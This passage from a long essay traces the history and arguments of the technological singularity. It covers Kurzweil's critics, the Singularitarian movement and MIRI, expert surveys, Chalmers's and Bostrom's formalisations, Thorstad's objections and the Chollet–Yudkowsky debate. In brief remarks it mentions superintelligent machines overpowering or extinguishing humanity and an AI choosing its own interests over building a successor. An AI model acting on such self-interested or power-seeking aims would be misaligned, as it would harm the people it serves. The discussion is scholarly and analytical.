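The biologist PZ Myers complained that the choice of events was arbitrary. The chart counts the rise of the mammals and the personal computer as one milestone each, as if they were changes of the same size. A chartmaker who can choose events this freely can produce almost any pattern.

Kurzweil answered the charge of arbitrary choice with a second chart, in the 2005 book, using milestones from fifteen lists compiled by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. These lists showed much the same line, so Kurzweil probably did not create the pattern by picking convenient events. But the chart does not answer Kelly, because the fifteen compilers all lived in the same era and had far better records of the recent past. Modis, who had gathered much of this data, did not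 think it pointed to a singularity either. Prices of computing are much better evidence for acceleration, because no one has to judge which events were historically important.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might continue to improve, but they thought the software needed for a singularity by 2045 would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows this kind of research. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

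Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's basic design must be much simpler than its trillions of connections suggest, because the genome that specifies it can be compressed to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that most of the brain must consist of patterns that repeat many times. Moravec had made the same observation in 1998. Kurzweil also denied that software lags behind hardware. On one standard problem in mathematical planning, computers had become 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

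Neither reply fully answers the objection. A short description can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The planning problem was precisely defined, so programmers always knew whether they had made progress, but nobody had a comparable definition of general intelligence.

Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would be slow, but AI developers made progress without waiting for it. In 2005, Kurzweil had called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists do not have them. The trained neural networks behind today's leading systems did not come from a theory of the brain, and even their developers often cannot explain in detail how they work. Moravec had come closer to foreseeing these networks in 1998, when he noted that as computers became faster, programs that learned from examples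 did better than programs that people had carefully written by hand. He expected learning to matter more as computing power grew.

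## The singularity as a movement and as a belief, 1991 to 2025

Kurzweil presented the singularity as something a forecaster could predict from charts. A smaller group thought it depended on what people did, and set out to bring it about.

### From believers to activists

The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when Mark Plus used it for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Plus was one of the Extropians, a circle of enthusiasts for life extension and other radical technologies. Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would do something about a singularity. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, quotes him recalling that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, got it, and defined it "to involve activism".

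Eliezer Yudkowsky was 19 when he opened a mailing list for Singularitarians in April 1999. Its charter described members as wanting the singularity "as fast as possible" and barred general debate about the future. On January 1, 2000, he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed using open-source AI software to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to make a singularity more likely. He defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technical means, but did not specify whether that meant greater than one person or greater than humanity. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, so someone who hoped to be the first to copy their mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind did not qualify, even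 if they wanted a singularity.

Activism made mistakes more dangerous, because an activist who is wrong about how superhuman machines will behave may help to build something harmful, while a believer who is wrong about them has only made a bad forecast.

### An institute that reversed its goal

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. When the institute gained tax-exempt status the following spring, Yudkowsky announced that its long-term purpose was to bring about the singularity directly. The institute, now called MIRI, says its founders were in a hurry because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral (MIRI, 2024).

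Yudkowsky lost confidence in that assumption in stages. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. He later concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a superhuman machine that would be good for people.

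MIRI has since moved much further from its first goal. It now says human extinction is the default outcome if companies build smarter-than-human AI, and it calls for a halt to AI development until someone works out how to control it.

### The Summits and the University

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit as a one-day meeting at Stanford University in May 2006. It became an annual conference, held in San Francisco, San Jose or New York until 2012. Speakers included sympathisers such as Sandberg and Hanson, and also the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was much more doubtful.

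The institute's own budget was small. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter before the first Summit, and that Edwin Evans and Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn later matched up to $125,000. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported $230,000 from its latest winter fundraiser.

The contacts mattered more than the donations. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Summit and used it to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Although Yudkowsky spent most of the years between 2010 and 2023 warning about AGI projects, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

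Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, and it opened at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley in 2009. Despite its name, it mainly offered short courses on fast-moving technologies to entrepreneurs and executives. *The Singularity Wars* explains that the University and the Institute were separate bodies that pursued very different aims, although Kurzweil had served on the Institute's board.

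In December 2012 the University bought the Summit. The Institute planned to spend the money on mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, according to 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It chose such a bland name partly because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013).

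### What the new words left out

Other people were dropping the word too. Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that "singularity" had become a suitcase word, packed with too many incompatible meanings. Bostrom made a similar complaint in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and preferred more precise terms partly because the word had also picked up utopian and almost religious overtones.

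"AGI" and "superintelligence" are more precise than the older term "singularity" because they describe how capable a machine is, which researchers can try to test, rather than what happens to the world. A company can therefore announce that it has built AGI without saying whether progress will accelerate or whether anyone can foresee the result. The usual definitions of AGI also compare the machine with one person, while "singularity" included a claim about humanity as a whole. People who stopped using the word had to make that claim separately or leave it out.

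*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) interprets the preference for terms such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI" as a sign of growing consensus that measured trends are a better guide than speculation about runaway intelligence. But people can avoid the word "singularity" out of embarrassment and still hold the idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. One scientist at a leading AI company defended the word "singularity" even "though it is mocked", because they could not foresee what would follow the arrival of something that improved itself so quickly.

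### The comparison with religion

The religious overtones came partly from the movement itself. In a section headed "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, the *Principles* hold out the possibility of a true utopia and endless life. Kurzweil called the singularity humanity's destiny and expected intelligence to spread until it filled the universe. He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. But the *Principles* also insist that the singularity is "non-mystical", and ask anyone who identifies it with a religious apocalypse to keep quiet about it. Yudkowsky replied "This is not a cult" when someone on a mailing list suggested calling believers "Eliezerarians".

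Fisher and Severini list critics who accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for religious argument, starting with the *Boston Globe* columnist Alex Beam in 2005. The philosopher John Gray wrote in 2011 that the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths in which a world-changing event is about to interrupt history. The fullest comparison is *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), in which the religion scholar Robert Geraci found the same pattern in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to enter it in new and better bodies.

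This describes Kurzweil and the early Singularitarians well, but it fits other versions of the idea badly. Solomonoff did not promise anyone a new body, and Good was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. MIRI is a harder case. It gave up its central belief in response to an argument, which critics would not expect a cult to do. But a story in which superhuman minds destroy humanity still resembles a religious apocalypse, even though it has no heaven.

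### Does it matter why people believe?

Horgan had described the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he put this charge to Yudkowsky directly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. He argued that whether an AI's improvements to itself would build up or stall depends on how much better programs can get, not on whether some believers are escapists. He compared this with checking a closet for goblins, where the way to find out is to look inside, even if believing in goblins is childish.

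He is right logically, and a critic who stops at the resemblance to religion has not shown that anything in Good's argument is false. But outsiders often can't check the argument and rely on the judgment of people who have studied it. If some people would believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming, as Yudkowsky allows, then the number and fervour of believers are weak evidence that it is. Motives can also suggest where to look for errors. When a forecaster hopes to live forever, it makes sense to check the steps that bring the date forward, such as Kurzweil's assumption that computing power would double ever more quickly. The same goes for critics, who may have their own reasons to find the idea absurd.

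Steven Pinker questioned the evidence for a singularity in a 2008 collection of opinions in *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that being able to picture a future does not make it likely or even possible, and recalled the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood, none of which had arrived. This is a fair answer to anyone who offers a vivid story as proof, but it doesn't refute Good or Solomonoff, who gave reasons for expecting a feedback loop. A list of failed predictions also leaves out things that people imagined and then built, such as Moon rockets.

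### Agency, distraction and inevitability

Other critics worried more about what the belief does to people who hold it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that technology does not create itself, because people write the programs and supply the data. He argued that a society that attributes progress to machines will give those people less money, credit and control. In 2010 he wrote in the *New York Times* that such ideas were "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many influential technologists. He was warning about a new religion, but the Singularity Institute quoted the line in a notice about its own work as evidence of the idea's reach.

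In 2015 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity an urban legend. He thought it distracted people from a nearer danger, that they would give authority to machines far too stupid for it. The less likely the singularity is, the more serious this distraction becomes. Yudkowsky conceded to Horgan that if no intelligence explosion is coming, all of MIRI's work may be unnecessary. If one is fairly likely, worrying about it is no more of a distraction than worrying about war. People can also prepare for both dangers, and some measures, such as keeping humans in charge of important decisions, address both.

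Fisher and Severini make the strongest political criticism. People who think AGI is inevitable have a powerful reason to build it before their rivals do, and the resulting race seems to confirm their forecast. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI supports their argument, since people who took the idea seriously helped start and fund both companies.

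Yudkowsky's closet analogy fails here, because looking in a closet cannot put a goblin there. Belief cannot change how far an AI could improve itself, but it can change whether anyone builds that AI, how soon, and how carefully. So the reply to Horgan defends the claim that a self-improving AI would cause an explosion, but not the claim that the explosion is coming whatever people decide.

### What researchers said when asked

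Fisher and Severini also suspect that the belief survived in a more respectable form. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and used surveys of experts instead, but about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend such conferences may already have absorbed the idea.

A later series of surveys drew on a much wider group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences, in 2015. One question outlined an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Asked how likely this was to be broadly correct, the researchers answered:

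- quite likely (81 to 100 per cent): 12 per cent of respondents
- likely (61 to 80 per cent): 17 per cent
- about even (41 to 60 per cent): 21 per cent
- unlikely (21 to 40 per cent): 24 per cent
- quite unlikely (0 to 20 per cent): 26 per cent

Half of them therefore thought the argument was probably wrong, but only about a quarter thought it quite unlikely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the median answers with those from two later rounds. Some questions are about what would follow "human-level" machines, which the surveys define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

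| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Progress is dramatically faster 2 years after human-level machines | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Progress is dramatically faster 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

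Answers about what would happen after human-level machines arrived hardly changed in seven years, even though ChatGPT appeared between the last two rounds and respondents came to expect such machines more than a decade earlier. The typical respondent expected a large acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one.

These are the opinions of the 15 per cent of researchers who replied in 2023, and skill at building AI does not make anyone good at forecasting. The main question also assumes that machines already do nearly all research and development, and so have replaced whole research communities. The answers therefore don't cover whether a machine that surpassed every individual researcher would be enough to start the explosion.

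The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that opinion had split by 2025, with researchers at the leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than those at universities. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and far from random, since 182 people were invited and many of those who took part had published on self-improvement or came through AI safety networks. The split may exist because company researchers can see unreleased systems, because they work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress, or both.

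## Philosophers restate the argument and define kinds of superintelligence, 2010 to 2024

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers examined the reasoning behind the intelligence explosion argument. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit in New York the year before, and regretted that academics had mostly ignored the subject. His paper restates Good's few lines as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

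### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
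3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. The timescales are deliberately cautious, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

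Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could eventually simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, because a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and developers have extended the method many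 times, so this premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

The third premise contains Good's feedback loop. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and every machine can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original creator. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++. But if each gain were only half the one before, the machines would never reach that level.

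### Without a single scale of intelligence

A 10 per cent gain in intelligence makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale. Chalmers admits that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Some psychologists and philosophers also doubt that intelligence is a single thing.

So he restates the argument with two abilities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, so that systems with more G can create systems with proportionally more still. Programming skill might be an example. H is an ability people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, and it must rise if G rises far enough. If both conditions hold, an explosion in G brings an explosion in H, and the argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

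H can even increase in different machines from those in which G increases. Chalmers gives happiness as an example. A machine that is very good at design may not be happier as a result, but it may be better at creating happy machines.

### What could break the chain

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain may be smaller than the last.
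- **Correlation obstacles.** Machines may keep getting better at programming without getting better at anything else that matters to people.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines may be able to create something more intelligent and not do it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. He worries more about diminishing returns. His main answer is that small differences in ability can have large effects, as when Alan Turing helped to bring about the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also argues that even if gains in intelligence shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. A machine only a fifth more intelligent than its designers but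 a hundred times as fast could do a century of thinking in a year.

Chalmers considers motives the likeliest obstacle. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interest. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not block such machines, for fear that a foreign power would build them first.

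### One person or biological humanity

Chalmers defines all three of his levels by comparing a machine with an individual human. A machine counts as AI+ if it surpasses the most intelligent human, even if a university department could still outperform it. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It would presumably surpass humanity as well, since no number of mice could do what one person does, but the definition does not require this.

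The formal version of the argument is less clear, because it starts the chain with "us" and assumes that we can create something with more G than we have. As in Good's argument, "us" could mean one designer or the whole community of designers.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute take as their end point machines whose capabilities go beyond those of "biological humanity as a whole". Copying is one way to reach that point, since digital minds might soon outnumber people. Solomonoff had tried to calculate this same step from one machine to many.

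### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom examines the ways a mind could surpass ours. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and found it clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject.

A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom wrote, such a mind would watch it fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would really be about an hour and a quarter.)

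A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Bostrom imagined a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the scientific ability of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 such people alive at once. He added that such a society would not necessarily be wiser or better off.

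A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compared its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. A million chimpanzees with a million years to think would not produce a theory of gravity, and some problems may be beyond humans in the same way.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, points out that a group can match a fast mind only if it can divide up the work. Someone who thinks ten times as fast can find a fact online in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one person would. People in a group also lose time talking to each other.

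The guide's readers disagreed about how much MegaEarth would gain from its geniuses. One had compared lists of important discoveries and reported that the number per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, because nobody can read or fund all the good work. Another, who had published experiments on graphene, thought the problems had become harder. The first graphene experiments were simple, but within a few years a publishable result required extremely delicate work. Poor organisation would especially hold back a collective superintelligence, while harder problems would slow down all three forms.

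### Can each form produce the others?

Bostrom thought the three forms would be good at different tasks at first but could all achieve the same things in the end, because each could create the other two. A fast mind would have time to invent a better kind of mind, and a large enough community could invent one too. A better mind could design faster hardware or organise many copies of itself.

This is plausible if ordinary human thinking, given enough time or people, can discover how to build something better than itself. Chalmers makes the same assumption when he says that people can build AI+. If the assumption is false, a fast mind might never become more than fast, a possibility Vinge raised when he distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. The claim also includes no timescale, so a collective superintelligence that took two centuries to produce a better mind would still satisfy it.

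Bostrom compares the speed and quality forms of superintelligence with a typical human mind, but he compares the collective form with any existing thinking system, including companies, scientific fields and perhaps humanity as a whole. But earlier, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he had refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one brain. For instance, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

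| Term | What the machine has to surpass | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | Individual |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human, by as much as that person surpasses a mouse | Individual |
| End point of the explosion (Muehlhauser and Salamon) | Biological humanity as a whole | Collective |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | A typical human mind, in speed | Individual |
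| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | A typical human mind, in kind | Individual |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Any existing thinking system | Collective, if organisations count |

### An explosion in eighteen months

Bostrom also estimated how quickly a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his formula, the speed at which the machine's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by recalcitrance, his term for the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

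In one example, he supposed that a roughly constant human effort had been doubling the ability of machines every eighteen months. Constant effort can only do this if each unit becomes easier to add as ability rises. He then let the machine contribute to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence. Let I be that intelligence, with I = 1 when the machine contributes as much as everyone outside it. The model becomes

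dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

where k is 0.0385 per month, the value that gives a doubling every eighteen months from outside effort alone. With the machine's help, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence has quadrupled after about a year, it is a thousand times its starting value just before the end of the eighteenth month, and then the formula reaches infinity.

Chalmers and Bostrom both made assumptions about how improvements build on one another, but few critics examined those assumptions closely. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on his assumption, the proportionality thesis. A philosopher at Vanderbilt University eventually did so.

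### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow at an accelerating rate by many orders of magnitude. He argues that this claim is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, and that many quantities that once grew explosively have levelled off. His example is the population curve behind the doomsday equation.

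Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

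Bottlenecks could also slow the loop. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits are a related problem, because the transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide, and a chip overheats if it uses too much power.

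His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power produced only steady gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

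Thorstad finds that, against these doubts, supporters of the explosion have assumed rapid growth more than they have argued for it. Chalmers's example of Turing covers one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made, so it cannot show that the proportionality thesis would hold through many rounds. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

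Bostrom gave five reasons to expect easy progress. Three are ordinary improvements, such as faster hardware or training a machine on the Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that these would help, but sees no reason why they would lead to superintelligence. The other two, a single software insight and a machine whose general reasoning becomes good enough to improve itself, mostly restate what Bostrom was trying to prove.

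### Harder problems do not always stop an explosion

Harris's *Summary* (2024) outlined the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, replied that standard economic models produce hyperbolic growth even if ideas become much harder to find. In these models, such growth requires AI that can replace people in most useful work and an economy that can turn its output into more AI workers.

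Thorstad's own figure for computer chips shows how this can happen. If computing power doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times while the research effort rose eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore needed about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If the chips did all the research themselves, each doubling of their power would also double the available effort, so the next doubling would take about 57 per cent as long. If the first took two years, the whole infinite series of doublings would take about four years and eight months. The total is four years in Yudkowsky's series, where the problems never get harder.

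Thorstad agreed with Sevilla that a strong enough growth assumption can always overcome diminishing returns, but he wanted to see an argument for that assumption. He added that diminishing returns are only one of his five reasons for doubt. The chip calculation is not such an argument, because it relies on the assumptions that research effort rises in step with computing power, that machines never duplicate one another's work, and that factories can keep up.

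Bottlenecks are a better objection to it. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brainpower is arguably the main limit on the development of civilisation. If he was right, adding machine minds would remove that limit, but something else would then become the bottleneck. One reader of Harris's summary replied that AI developers can often work around a shortage, such as by using more computing power to make up for a lack of data. Another asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman chess programs. But chess is an easy case, because a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the physical world.

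The objection about steady gains depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers had warned. Thorstad concludes from the eighteenfold rise in effort that recalcitrance has been increasing. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. If improvement is measured in computing power, recalcitrance fell enormously, because the last of those 21 doublings added about a million times as much computing power as the first. Recalcitrance rose only if each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence. Settling the matter would require measuring how much faster a better machine improves the next one, and none of the three philosophers had such a measurement.

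### How large a speed-up counts?

The dispute was partly about what the word "singularity" should cover. Sevilla had mentioned growth up to ten times faster than in today's richest economies. Thorstad replied that an economy growing at a steady 10 per cent a year is growing fast but not accelerating, and that he was writing about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett saw little difference between the two, because economists generally think new technology is the main cause of long-run growth. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed using the word if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, which requires growth of about 26 per cent a year. Harris suspected that some people had in mind machines able to do most jobs, while others meant machines able to overpower everyone.

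Thorstad's criticism is strongest against the boldest forecasts. Bostrom thought the transition would very likely take between minutes and years, but neither his model nor his list of possible improvements justifies that much confidence. The criticism is weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, one doubling every four and a half years would reach it in thirty years. Such ordinary exponential growth would not fit Bostrom's idea of an explosion. But Chalmers's conclusion still depends on the doublings continuing that long, and his remark about Turing does not show that they would.

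A speed-up can be very large even if it eventually ends. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect very rapid progress even if AI systems do not improve themselves, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. Thorstad's objections to endless self-improvement do not rule this out. A tenfold limit of the kind he describes would allow ten years of research in one. However, bottlenecks in laboratories and factories could stretch the few years into many more.

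## Whether surpassing every person means surpassing humanity

Thorstad doubted that machine intelligence would keep growing quickly. Another objection to Good's argument is that even a machine better than every person at everything might be less capable than all of them together.

### Civilisation as the designer

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". In his view, a child born ten thousand years ago with the potential of a great scientist would never have learned to read, and would have met few problems hard enough to develop that potential. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence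 explosion* (2017).

Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. No single person can build an advanced AI system. Civilisation does it, using mathematics, chip factories and power stations that took generations to develop.
2. A machine better than any person adds one more contributor, however good.
3. One contributor makes little difference to an effort on that scale.
4. So the machine cannot quickly produce a much better successor, and AI keeps improving at the pace of civilisation.

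Chollet added that civilisation has long been improving its own ability to solve problems, and that the result has been only steady progress in science. He judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

Research on cultural evolution supports the first step. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call a society a "collective brain". According to *Animal and human innovation*, they credit human inventiveness to social learning and criticise the idea that it comes from unusually inventive individuals. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* states that an innovation doesn't need a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron. The paper lists three influences on a society's inventiveness: how much its members learn from one another, how accurately they pass ideas on, and how varied the ideas are.

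Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, and its few thousand people later stopped making bone tools. Henrich thought the island had too few people to preserve difficult skills. Other researchers dispute this explanation, and comparisons of other societies have not always found that larger populations have more complex tools.

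Even if Henrich is right, his theory describes brains that start with almost no knowledge and learn from other people. A machine trained on a large part of what people have written starts with much of humanity's collective knowledge.

### Go and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the board game Go. Players had built up their knowledge of it over many centuries by recording games and learning from masters. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. One system had surpassed everything civilisation knew about Go. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks a single machine can't do the same in AI design has to explain how the two problems differ.

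A Go program gets the result of each game with very little computation, but an AI researcher may have to train a model for days on expensive chips to learn whether an idea works. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still fit 50 years of research into one year.

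Chollet had also argued that if intelligence alone were so powerful, the people with the highest IQs would solve problems that nobody else could, and would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human beings differ very little from one another, since nobody has a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. He thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees was a better guide to what a large difference in intelligence can do.

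Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI, refutes the general claim that no single machine can outdo a civilisation at anything. He said at the start that he was not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and the reply leaves open how much better than a person a machine would have to be to outdo civilisation at designing AI.

### How much thinking humanity does

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) multiplied seven billion people by 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second to get about 10²⁶ operations a second, the total that Kurzweil had used for all living people. Yudkowsky thought this figure greatly overstated what a machine has to beat, because most people are not scientists, and those who are need sleep, spend years at school learning what others already know, and can share ideas only through slow channels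 such as speech.

He asked his readers to imagine seven billion copies of von Neumann who could read one another's minds. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than anyone else's, so the copies would do about as many operations a second as today's population, but they would surely achieve far more.

To estimate roughly how large the discount could be, suppose 100,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year on improving AI. On average, about 23,000 are working at any moment. At Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations a second per brain, they perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in total, less than one part in 400,000 of the total for humanity. The world's AI chips can already perform several hundred times as many operations a second as those 23,000 people, although nobody knows how to turn all of that capacity into research.

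Chollet could answer that the sum leaves out the chipmakers, farmers and teachers those researchers depend on. But a machine could rely on the same economy, at least at first. How large a group it has to surpass depends on the task. Doing better research than the people who work on AI is a much smaller task than managing without everyone else's work.

### One champion against a crowd

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the Internet against a "World Team". Yudkowsky reports that more than 50,000 people took part at least once and that about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything in his life.

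Both sides of the argument can cite this game. Working together helped the team play far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but about 5,000 people still lost to one. Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of speech. A player who had analysed a position could not copy that state of mind into a hundred others and have each explore a different continuation.

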